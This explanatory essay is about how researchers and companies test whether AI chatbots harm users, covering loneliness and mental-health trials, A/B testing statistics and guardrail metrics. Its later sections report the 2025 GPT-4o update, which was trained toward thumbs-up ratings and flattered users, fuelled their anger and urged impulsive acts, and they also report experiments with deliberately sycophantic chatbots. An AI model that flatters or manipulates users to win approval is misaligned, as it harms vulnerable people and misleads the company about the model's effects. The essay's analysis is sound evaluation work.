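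Researchers randomly assigned who got the voice version, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link between longer use and loneliness is a correlation. Lonely people may talk more. Critics made this point soon after the trial appeared, and added that the effects were small and that people used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average. They thought it more plausible that distress led people to the chatbot than that such brief use made them lonely.

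They also objected to the statistics. The MIT and OpenAI researchers had predicted each person's final loneliness from how lonely they were at the start and how much they used the chatbot. The critics wanted them to predict the change in loneliness instead. They imagined a very lonely man whose score improves from 32 to 22 but is still above everyone else's, and worried that the analysis would blame his heavy use for his high final score. This objection is weaker. Here is the original model, and below it the same model with the starting score subtracted from both sides:

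final = a + b × start + c × use

final − start = a + (b − 1) × start + c × use

The coefficient on use, c, is the same in both, and either way the model compares the lonely man with other people who started out just as lonely. This comparison can still mislead, because a questionnaire measures starting loneliness imperfectly and because events during the four weeks can change both loneliness and use. If a man's relationship ends in week two, he may become lonelier and also turn to the chatbot more, and adjusting for his week-one score will not separate the effect of the breakup from the effect of the chatbot.

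The critics emphasize instead that participants were on average less lonely after the study than before. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so this isn't an experimental result either. Loneliness can fall for other reasons, as it did in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI well-being programme at several universities. Students became less lonely over the semester whether or not they had the programme, probably because they were all settling in. The programme's effect was statistically significant but tiny, with a standardized coefficient of 0.03. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed the whole decline to the programme.

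The critics were right that the way to learn about dose is to randomize it, and they warned that their argument was not evidence that chatbots are safe. A trial in Mexico has since randomized how long people could keep using an app.

### Giving people access

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a conversational AI agent with a mood diary and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The other half had to wait six months for access. Meanwhile, they could do whatever they would otherwise have done, including seeing a therapist, so the comparison is realistic for a health service deciding whether to offer the app.

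Over six months, access to the app improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that the average woman with the app was doing better than about 61% of the women without it. The women with the app also slept better, felt less isolated and missed less work. They were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, though Angelucci and colleagues estimate that the extra therapy explains at most 5% of the gain in mental health.

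The results for severe symptoms matter more for a safety claim. Access lowered the share of women with severe depression by 2.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the control group's rate, and the share with severe anxiety by 2.3 points. Both effects are statistically significant, so the trial provides positive evidence that the app didn't increase severe depression or anxiety overall. But the app could still have harmed some women. For example, depression would also fall by 2.7 points if the app brought 4 in every 100 women out of severe depression and caused it in 1.3. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, also omits the question about suicidal thoughts that is in the standard nine-question form.

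After three months, the researchers randomly extended access for half of the women who had the app. Those women used it 39% more but did no better or worse than the others. This comparison provides evidence about dose, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked, but the extra use came to only 68 minutes. The women who still had access in week 26 averaged about four hours of use over the six months, and only 10% of them opened the app that week. The results therefore describe the effects of having Mindsurf available, not of talking to it daily for six months.

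The trial tested Mindsurf's agent, which is built to discuss only mental health. Professionals review some of its conversations, and another AI system looks for signs of acute distress. So a company could not cite this trial to show that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for women in distress.

A longer trial with a different chatbot found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes its results, which were published in JAMA Network Open. The trial enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got a maternal health chatbot, and the others got a children's book every month. A registry entry that matches the trial, *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, describes the chatbot, Rosie, as an educational tool that answers health questions, so there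 was less reason to expect it to relieve depression than there would be with a therapy app.

After a year, anxiety was 0.10 points higher in the chatbot group on a scale from 0 to 21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher. Depression was 0.23 points lower on a scale from 0 to 27, with an interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher. Yesil rightly presents this as a failure to help, but it is also fairly good evidence about harm, because the intervals exclude an average rise of one point on either scale. A company that had set a margin of one point in advance could have called the chatbot no worse than the books for average anxiety and depression.

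Two results from the same trial are harder to interpret. Participants who were pregnant when they enrolled reported more pregnancy complications if they had access to the chatbot, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that followed them over time. Within the chatbot group, those who used it more were more anxious, but that could again be because anxious people asked more questions.

ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) describes a trial with 1,297 parents in which the choice of comparator also mattered. After 15 days, parents who had talked to a chatbot were still keener to vaccinate their children than parents who had received no message. After 45 days, only parents who had received ordinary public health materials were still keener than the no-message group. A health department that already has leaflets would learn little from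 comparing the chatbot with no message.

### Taking AI away

As more people take up AI, researchers will struggle to recruit participants who have never used it. They can still ask existing users to stop. Economists have run such deactivation experiments with social media and found that people who stayed off it could end up socializing more offline and feeling better.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages sent from any device. Use of a rival assistant on a phone could have gone undetected unless the participant reported it. Among those who finished the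 study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The reported p-value of 0.028 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often and felt more supported. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working. They note that the trials of sycophantic and relationship-seeking chatbots also found little change in psychological well-being over similar periods.

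Their explanation is that people ask AI for things they once asked each other, such as a recipe or an idea for work, and so lose some company. Participants' own accounts modestly support this. About 8% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company that would otherwise have come from AI. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and another 42% little or no change.

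Stopping AI use reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the reduction was no larger among people who used AI for more time each day. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy daily use makes people lonely, although the trial did not randomize daily use or account age.

The loneliness result is suggestive but far from settled. Zhao and colleagues named two main hypotheses in advance, about loneliness and emotional state, but didn't correct for testing both. A simple correction would raise the p-value for loneliness to 0.056, just over the usual threshold. They also replaced their registered analysis with one that used more of the data, though the registered type of analysis, adjusted for dropouts, gave similar estimates. They had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. When a study finds an effect much smaller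 than it was designed to detect, chance has often inflated the estimate, so a replication might well find an effect below 0.10.

### Who disappears before the end

If people drop out of a trial for reasons related to how they feel, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. This problem, called attrition, is most dangerous when it differs between groups.

In the deactivation experiment, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The 14-day group had the harder task but stood to earn an $80 bonus, while the one-day group got $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group had busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and giving up AI would look better than it is.

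Lee bounds can show how much this could matter. To calculate them, the researcher removes people from the group with more finishers until the completion rates match, first removing those with the highest scores and then, in a separate calculation, those with the lowest. Here that means removing about 14% of the 14-day group's finishers. If loneliness follows a bell curve, cutting 14% from one end moves the average by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice the reported effect. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it ignores participants' initial loneliness and the interim surveys that many dropouts completed. Zhao and colleagues' adjusted analysis gave extra weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts. Attrition probably doesn't explain the result, but the data alone can't rule it out.

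The benefit appeared to grow to 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the experiment ended, but that estimate comes from even fewer people, because about 24% of the 14-day group and 34% of the one-day group were missing by then.

Other trials kept more of their participants. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95%, with no sign of a difference between conditions, perhaps because they paid a higher hourly rate for the follow-up. In Angelucci and colleagues' trial in Mexico, 95% of the women answered the survey after one month and 82% after six, again without a difference between the groups. The women also received a weekly message asking them to pick a happy, neutral or sad face, and those with the app were 9 percentage points less likely to reply. The researchers calculated Lee bounds for those answers.

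Equal dropout across groups helps keep the comparison of averages reliable, but it helps less with detecting rare harms. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 112 people dropped out between the conversation and the follow-up. If the advice had badly harmed 20 of them, the trial would have missed all 20 cases.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Nearly all the outcomes in these trials are answers to questionnaires. Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want, or notice changes in themselves that they would otherwise have overlooked. Psychologists call these demand effects. Drug researchers deal with them by giving the control group a dummy pill that looks identical, but participants who lose access to ChatGPT will know they have lost it.

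An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would appear if just one in ten people in the 14-day group understated their loneliness by one standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues asked the control group to abstain for a day partly to reduce such misreporting, by making everyone feel they had taken part in the same kind of study. Still, someone who gives up AI for two weeks while answering repeated questions about her social life can probably guess the hypothesis.

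The same experiment allows a rare check on self-reports. Two weeks after it ended, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group reported, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded time was 0.11 and far from statistically significant. The records cover fewer people and only one assistant, so both results could be right. But the same pattern would also appear if people who had just been paid to give up AI overstated how much they were still limiting their use.

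Angelucci and colleagues tested for demand effects more thoroughly than the others. They told a random subset of the women the study's main hypothesis, and the app's apparent benefits were no larger among them. The benefits were also no larger among women who had seemed most inclined at the start to give socially desirable answers, and women with the app didn't value taking part in the study more than women without it. These are good tests, though some women may have guessed the hypothesis before anyone told them.

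Their remaining argument is less convincing. They say that the app also improved sleep duration and performance on a reaction-time task, which are hard to fake. But they calculated sleep duration from the women's reported bedtimes and waking times, and the reaction-time task showed an improvement only after one month and no significant effect over the whole study. For demand alone to produce the full effect of 0.29, nearly three in ten women would have had to skew their answers by a whole standard deviation. That seems unlikely, but demand may account for part of the effect.

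In a trial that varies a feature of a chatbot, such as how sycophantic it is, participants need not know that others are using a blunter version. This is an advantage because they have less reason to guess what the researchers expect of them.

### Who agrees to take part

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and only 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. After the other entry requirements and the first survey, 625 remained. Someone who would want $500 a week probably depends on AI more, for work or for company, and people who refuse to work without it won't join for any payment a trial could afford. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of stopping on people who are willing to stop for $40 a week. The effect on others could be larger if AI has displaced more of their social life, or it could have the opposite sign if they rely on AI for company.

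In Mexico, 825,727 people saw the advertisements and 31,259 clicked on them. The trial was open to women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress, a household income below a set limit and no graduate degree. The 1,964 who took part had also signed a pledge to complete the study. The researchers sensibly chose this group because the app is meant for women with poor access to care. But these women were interested in getting help from an app, so the result may not apply to people whose doctor or insurer gives them one they didn't ask for.

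Luettgau and colleagues recruited a sample that broadly matched the UK census, as close to the general adult public as any of these trials came. Even so, they told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support. They chose a single short conversation for ethical reasons. The cases that have caused the most alarm involve people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for weeks, and no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign people to that.

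The people most at risk are therefore the least likely to appear in a trial. None of these trials specifically recruited people with psychosis, and most were limited to adults. The maternal trial was open to people aged 14 and over, but the average age of its participants was 33.

### Average harms and rare harms

These trials indicate that a large average harm to mood, anxiety or depression is unlikely over weeks to a year in adults like those who enrolled. The evidence is strongest for lightly used specialized apps and weaker for the general-purpose chatbots that most people use, whose longest trials lasted about a month.

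Two trials suggest that AI use can harm social life. Stopping AI for two weeks reduced loneliness a little, and three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with human company. Either result could be wrong, but they are consistent even though the trials had different designs and weaknesses. In the Mexican trial, however, the app reduced isolation, which suggests that the effect depends on what a system encourages people to do.

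An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is too small for most people to notice in themselves, but it can matter in a large population. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 10% of people are above some cut-off for serious loneliness. If AI use made everyone lonelier by that amount, the share above the cut-off would rise to 11.9%, which is 1.9 million more people among 100 million users.

These results provide almost no evidence about rare harms, which barely change an average. The sycophancy studies, the advice trial, the Mexican and maternal trials, the deactivation experiment and the MIT and OpenAI trial enrolled about 9,300 people in total. If all of them had used a chatbot that causes severe distress in 1 in 10,000 users, the expected number of cases would be just under one.

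## How technology firms run A/B tests

The companies that run chatbots can detect much rarer harms than outside researchers can, because they can randomize millions of their own users. An A/B test is a randomized experiment on a product's live users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts from three days to three months. They usually test whether a change, such as reordering the posts in a feed, makes people click more or come back more often. The same method can compare rates of harm if the company records the harm.

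### Who gets which version

Suppose the company with the warmer chatbot tests its update on 10% of its users. It would normally randomize accounts, because randomizing single messages could give one person both versions in the same conversation. Its software combines each account's ID with the name of the experiment and scrambles the result into a number from 0 to 99. Accounts numbered 0 to 4 get the update, those numbered 5 to 9 stay on the old version as the comparison group, and the rest stay out of the experiment. An account keeps its number throughout the experiment, so a user who logs in on another device sees the same version. The next experiment has a different name, so the software reshuffles the accounts.

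Starting with a small share of users limits the damage from a bad update. Companies often raise the share in steps, but a gradual release is an experiment only if the company randomly selects which users get the update first.

Firms run many experiments at once, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) warns that the growing complexity of their software makes bugs that break the random assignment of users more likely. In 2020, a bug gave some users of a Microsoft product duplicate device IDs. A few days after those users received new IDs, one of the product's A/B tests turned out to have too many people on the new version.

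Some users in an A/B test never encounter the difference between the versions. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) distinguishes three steps: the software assigns the account to a version, the app activates that version's settings, and the user reaches the point where the versions differ, which engineers call the trigger. For the chatbot, the trigger is starting a conversation. Users who never start one dilute the measured effect. The company can safely exclude them, even though excluding people after randomization usually causes bias, because nobody can react to an update before seeing it, so the same kinds of people start a first conversation in both groups. The company has to keep everyone who does start a conversation in the analysis, including those who quit after one and those whose app failed to load the update.

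The company must also define the trigger the same way for both groups. If a shop adds a box for coupon codes to its checkout page and analyses only the customers who saw the box, it will have nobody to compare them with.

### Checking for missing users

Before anyone looks at the results, the company compares the sizes of the groups with the planned split. A gap too large to be chance, known as a sample ratio mismatch, means something has added users to one group or removed them from it. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's A/B tests have this problem. Microsoft hides a test's results until the test passes this check. A test fails if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 0.05% of the time.

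Judging a split requires the number of users as well as the percentages. If the company planned to divide 1,000 users evenly, a split of 520 to 480 is no cause for concern. With a million users, a split of 502,000 to 498,000 indicates a problem, although it is much closer to even.

A team at Microsoft's news site MSN once increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. The A/B test seemed to show that people engaged with the site less, but it failed a data-quality check. Some people had used the longer display so heavily that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them from the data. After the team fixed the error, the test showed that the longer display had increased engagement.

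Microsoft concludes that missing users are often the ones most affected by the change. This matters for safety because people distressed by a chatbot may delete it, and a check that compares group sizes will miss a small number of such losses. Suppose the company that runs the chatbot puts 1.6 million people on each version, and 1,600 of those on the old version fall into severe distress. On the new version 2,400 do, and this increase of 800 is five times what the company tolerates. But 800 of those 2,400 people delete the app before the company records their distress, so it counts 1,600 cases in each group and sees no harm. The check doesn't flag the 800 missing users either, because with this many people it flags only a difference of about 6,200 or more. To find the harm, the company would have to follow up with the people who left, for example by surveying them.

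### Looking at the results early

Dashboards show the results of an A/B test as they come in, and teams are tempted to stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. Stopping then makes false alarms much more common. Even when two versions are identical, the measured difference between them drifts up and down by chance as data arrive. A team that tests only once, at the planned end, has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. Testing every day gives it many more chances to find one, and if it stops when it does, it never sees the difference fade.

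Someone who keeps testing the data as they arrive, with no limit on the number of tests, will eventually raise a false alarm. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, calculates that testing after every observation, up to 150 observations, raises a false alarm 26.1% of the time. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested the data after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the surveys produced a false alarm.

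Checking a safety test's results early can also produce false reassurance. If the company runs its non-inferiority test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first pass, an update whose true increase in harm equals the margin will pass about 10% of the time instead of the 2.5% expected from a single test.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. By Miller's figures, a company that checks the results ten times should require significance at 1% each time to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. But this works only if the company sets the number of checks in advance. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) offers a more flexible method, which limits false alarms to 5% however often people check and whenever they decide to stop.

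The idea is easiest to see with a gambler who starts with $1, plays a fair game and cannot go into debt. The chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. Johari and colleagues compute a score that behaves like her money if the update makes no difference:

score = average, over possible effects, of (probability of the data given that effect) / (probability of the data given no effect)

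The company decides beforehand how to weight each possible effect in the average. The score starts at 1. If the update makes no difference, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company can declare a difference as soon as it does.

The company can repeat the calculation with any other effect size in place of "no effect". At each look, the effect sizes whose scores are below 20 form an interval, and the series of these intervals is called a confidence sequence. The chance that every interval contains the true effect is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that guarantee only for a single look planned in advance. With a confidence sequence, the company can therefore stop and claim non-inferiority as soon as the upper end of the current interval falls below its margin.

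In the simulated surveys, this approach kept false alarms below 5%, but its intervals are wider. When Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, and confidence sequences for only 20. With a common type of confidence sequence, a company needs more than twice as many users to get an interval as narrow as the ordinary one. If the true effect is twice as large as researchers planned for, though, they can stop after about a third of the planned sample on average. A company could therefore withdraw a badly harmful update well before the test was due to end.

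These methods are in commercial use. A large testing platform adopted the method by Johari and colleagues in January 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an Adobe service that uses confidence sequences.

### A launch rule with several metrics

An update can improve one outcome and worsen another, so the company needs a rule for combining the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used at Spotify, the music service. The rule gives each metric one or more roles and recommends release only if the results meet all four conditions below. The examples apply the rule to the invented chatbot update.

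| Role | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of users who return the next week | At least one success metric is significantly better |
| Guardrail | Cases of severe distress | Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | No success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse |
| Quality | Sizes of the two groups | No check finds a problem with the experiment |

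A guardrail metric is an outcome that must not get worse by more than a set margin, no matter how much other outcomes improve. For severe distress, the margin would be the 1 extra case per 10,000 users that the company tolerates.

An update needs to improve only one success metric, so each extra success metric gives a useless update another chance to appear successful by luck. Spotify's method therefore divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of success metrics. Guardrails don't need this correction because an update has to pass all of them, so adding more cannot make it easier for a harmful update to pass.

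Every extra guardrail gives a harmless update another chance to fail, just as every extra subgroup does. Experimenters using Spotify's method compensate by planning for enough users to give each test more power. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated an update that deserved release, with five success metrics and five guardrails, all unrelated. The rule approved the update 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them.

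A safety claim depends heavily on whether a harm is treated as a guardrail metric or only as a deterioration metric. In the small study of the update described earlier, severe distress would pass as a deterioration metric because the difference was not significant, but it would fail as a guardrail metric because the study could not rule out an increase well above the tolerance. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant deterioration is not evidence of safety, but they include the weaker test so that teams don't have to choose a margin for every metric.

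The deterioration test can still be useful for a guardrail metric. In a very large experiment, an increase can be within the margin but still statistically significant, and Spotify's rule would then block the release. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend running both tests in case the margin is too generous.

They also report that teams hesitate to use some metrics as guardrails because the experiment would need too many users. Severe distress would be an obvious one to leave out, since testing for it takes about 1.6 million users per version. A company could then truthfully announce that its update had passed every guardrail without having tested for severe distress, so the announcement means little unless the company also names the guardrails and their margins.

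Even a well-designed rule leaves room for judgment. Sigerson and colleagues found that platforms treat experimental results as one of several factors in deciding whether to launch. A rule also can't block a harm that nobody measured. A sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's A/B tests in 2025 because nobody had measured sycophancy.

### Shadow evaluation and the evidence ladder

Before releasing a new model, a company can run a shadow evaluation, in which the old and new models both answer the same live messages but users see only the old model's replies. The company then compares the two sets of replies for quality, safety and cost. Unlike a benchmark, this tests the new model on messages from real users, without exposing them to any dangerous replies it produces.

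Using the same messages for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each model answers a million messages, and the old model gives a harmful reply to 1,000 and the new one to 1,100. If the models answered different messages, the gap of 100 would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is barely significant. If they answered the same messages and both failed on 900 of them, those shared failures would cancel out. That would leave 200 failures by the new model alone and 100 by the old model alone, and the gap would be 5.8 standard errors.

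But shadow evaluation measures the new model's replies, not their effects on people. Users never see those replies, so they can't follow them, ignore them or become attached to the model. The comparison also becomes less realistic as a conversation goes on, because the user's next message responds to the old model's reply. The worry about the warmer chatbot is how weeks of conversation might affect someone, and shadow evaluation would reveal almost nothing about that.

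In a November 2026 paper that grew out of a roundtable of company and academic researchers, Chou and colleagues describe an "evidence ladder". Simulated users and other offline tests are at the bottom and help to screen ideas. Pilots and live experiments come next, for promising ideas. Long-term holdbacks are at the top. In these, a randomly chosen group stays on the old version after release so that the company can measure lasting effects. Chou and colleagues add that not every decision needs the whole ladder. That is sensible for a new button colour, but a claim that an update doesn't increase distress over six months needs evidence from near the top.

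The paper also reports broad agreement among its authors that detailed records of experiments are valuable and should include inconclusive and abandoned ones. Such records would also help outsiders judge safety claims, since a company that runs thousands of tests can easily find a few reassuring ones to publish. Several authors held, with little pushback, that companies should validate each kind of evidence for its intended use. For example, a company that uses a model to screen ideas should run live tests on a random sample of the ideas the model rejects.

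Opinions differ on whether AI products need new methods of evaluation. Some point out that guardrail metrics, controlled rollouts and anytime-valid monitoring still catch unexpected problems. Others think language models' output is so varied that companies also need richer evidence, such as screenshots, user reports and human review. For rare harms, both are probably right. A user's complaint can reveal a kind of harm nobody had thought to count, but companies need a comparison group to find out whether an update made that harm more common.

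They also disagreed about how to manage the growing number of metrics. Some focused on better infrastructure for running them all, and others on measuring how each metric relates to a company's main long-term goals, such as user retention and revenue. A company that took the second approach too literally might drop a measure of distress because distressed users kept paying.

### Experiments on people who never agreed

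Unlike the volunteers in the recruited trials, users in an A/B test usually have not agreed to take part. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms do not ask users for consent to such tests, and that users rarely know about the tests and lack the protections given to human subjects in research. The risk is usually minimal, because most tests compare things like the wording of a message. But a test of whether a chatbot increases severe distress is sensitive, and for sensitive topics the article suggests running the study somewhere the researchers can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

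The most famous dispute about consent concerns a study of "emotional contagion" that researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published in 2014. For one week in January 2012, they altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Many critics disagreed, and the journal later published an expression of concern.

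Defenders of A/B tests reply that a company that releases an update to everyone is also experimenting on its users without consent, but without a comparison group. Suppose the update causes 1 extra case of severe distress per 10,000 users in a month. A test that gives it to 1.6 million people would cause about 160 extra cases and have a good chance of revealing the harm. Releasing it untested to 800 million people would cause 80,000 extra cases in the first month, and the company might never find out. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, argues in a 2019 talk that organizations able to randomize often have an ethical obligation to do so. She adds in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, policies rest on the intuitions of whoever is in charge.

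*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, and of giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that this pattern can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. In most of the studies, each person rated only one option. Suppose 5% of people object to giving teachers a bonus and a different 5% object to giving them extra holidays. Each policy then has 95% support, but 10% of people have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both. The fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for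 seven of the nine scenarios, using new data on the correlation between people's ratings of the two policies. The experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less-liked policies 3.44, so this comparison showed no aversion to experiments. They argue that the famous corporate experiments caused outrage because they included objectionable policies, not because people object to experimentation itself.

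Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, responded by having the same people judge both the policies and the experiment. Some still approved of both policies but not of the experiment. This answers the statistical objection but doesn't settle why people object to experiments, because the description of an experiment can also reveal something that the description of a single policy does not, such as a doctor's uncertainty about which drug works better.

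An older case suggests another reason. In 2000, Amazon randomly charged customers different prices for the same DVDs and faced a severe backlash when they found out (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025, *Beyond ATE*). Many would presumably have accepted either price if everyone had paid it. They resented paying more than someone else, and only the experiment created that difference.

The argument for testing is strongest when the company would otherwise have released the update to everyone, because the test then exposes fewer people. It is weaker for the Facebook study, whose purpose was to learn how emotions spread rather than to try out a feature before release. The argument also does not justify experimenting on users without telling them. Asking each user for consent would shrink the sample and skew it towards people who volunteer, but a company could announce that it runs experiments and let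 people opt out beforehand. If 5% of users opted out, the comparison among the other 95% would still be unbiased, though it would no longer represent all users.

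## Choosing outcomes that capture harm

Randomization makes two groups of users comparable, but the company still chooses which outcomes to measure. If it measures only how much users like a new version, it can run a flawless A/B test and still approve a version that harms them. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company built and tested its April update. During training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested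 alone.

Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model on maths, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Staff experts also chatted with the model, which they call a "vibe check". OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side replies, and their usage patterns.

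The test scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. The company launched the model despite the experts' concerns because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of this behavior to change the model's system prompt. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

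A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The company had also trained the model to write replies that earn a thumbs-up and then tested it with the same kind of rating, so the model could pass by becoming more useful or more flattering.

Two New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). They report that the company A/B-tested a handful of candidates, and that users preferred the replies of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate users, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts are hard to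 reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

The reporters also found a problem with the comparator. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, even a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than a version that already flattered people.

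Hill and Valentino-DeVries uncovered nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are good evidence of what kinds of harm to look for, but they cannot show how much any update raised the risk, because the HH update was live for only a few days and some people among hundreds of millions would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI could not have estimated the increase at the time either, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

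OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Its most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results are good. That policy would have blocked HH's launch if the decision-makers had taken the experts' unease seriously.

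### What makes a surrogate valid

Thumbs-up ratings served as a surrogate outcome, a quick or cheap measure used in place of the benefit or harm that matters. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate, which is that once researchers know a person's surrogate outcome, also knowing which treatment the person got does not help them predict the real outcome. This condition holds only if the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome runs through the surrogate, so a strong correlation between the surrogate and the real outcome is not enough.

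Suppose that each extra point of satisfaction with a chatbot, on a seven-point scale, raises users' well-being by 2 points on a 100-point scale. An update that makes the chatbot warmer raises average satisfaction by half a point. It also leads some users to see their friends less, which lowers average well-being by 3 points.

change predicted from satisfaction = 2 × 0.5 = +1

actual change = 2 × 0.5 − 3 = −2

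Satisfaction does improve well-being here, but it doesn't capture the effect on friendships. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where the effect on a surrogate runs in the opposite direction to the effect on the real outcome.

The paradox can occur even if the update affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes loyal subscribers much more active and wavering ones slightly less active, so that average activity rises while more people cancel. The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose the update raises satisfaction by 0.5 points for 90% of users, whose well-being rises by 1 point for each point of satisfaction gained. It lowers satisfaction by 0.5 points for the other 10%, who are fragile and whose well-being falls by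 20 points for each point of satisfaction lost. Average satisfaction then rises by 0.4 points while average well-being falls by 0.55. If the company knew which users were fragile, it could avoid this error by analysing them separately.

Experiments with real chatbots have found similar conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less flattering one. People who got the sycophantic one rated its replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again, but about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose, though they checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

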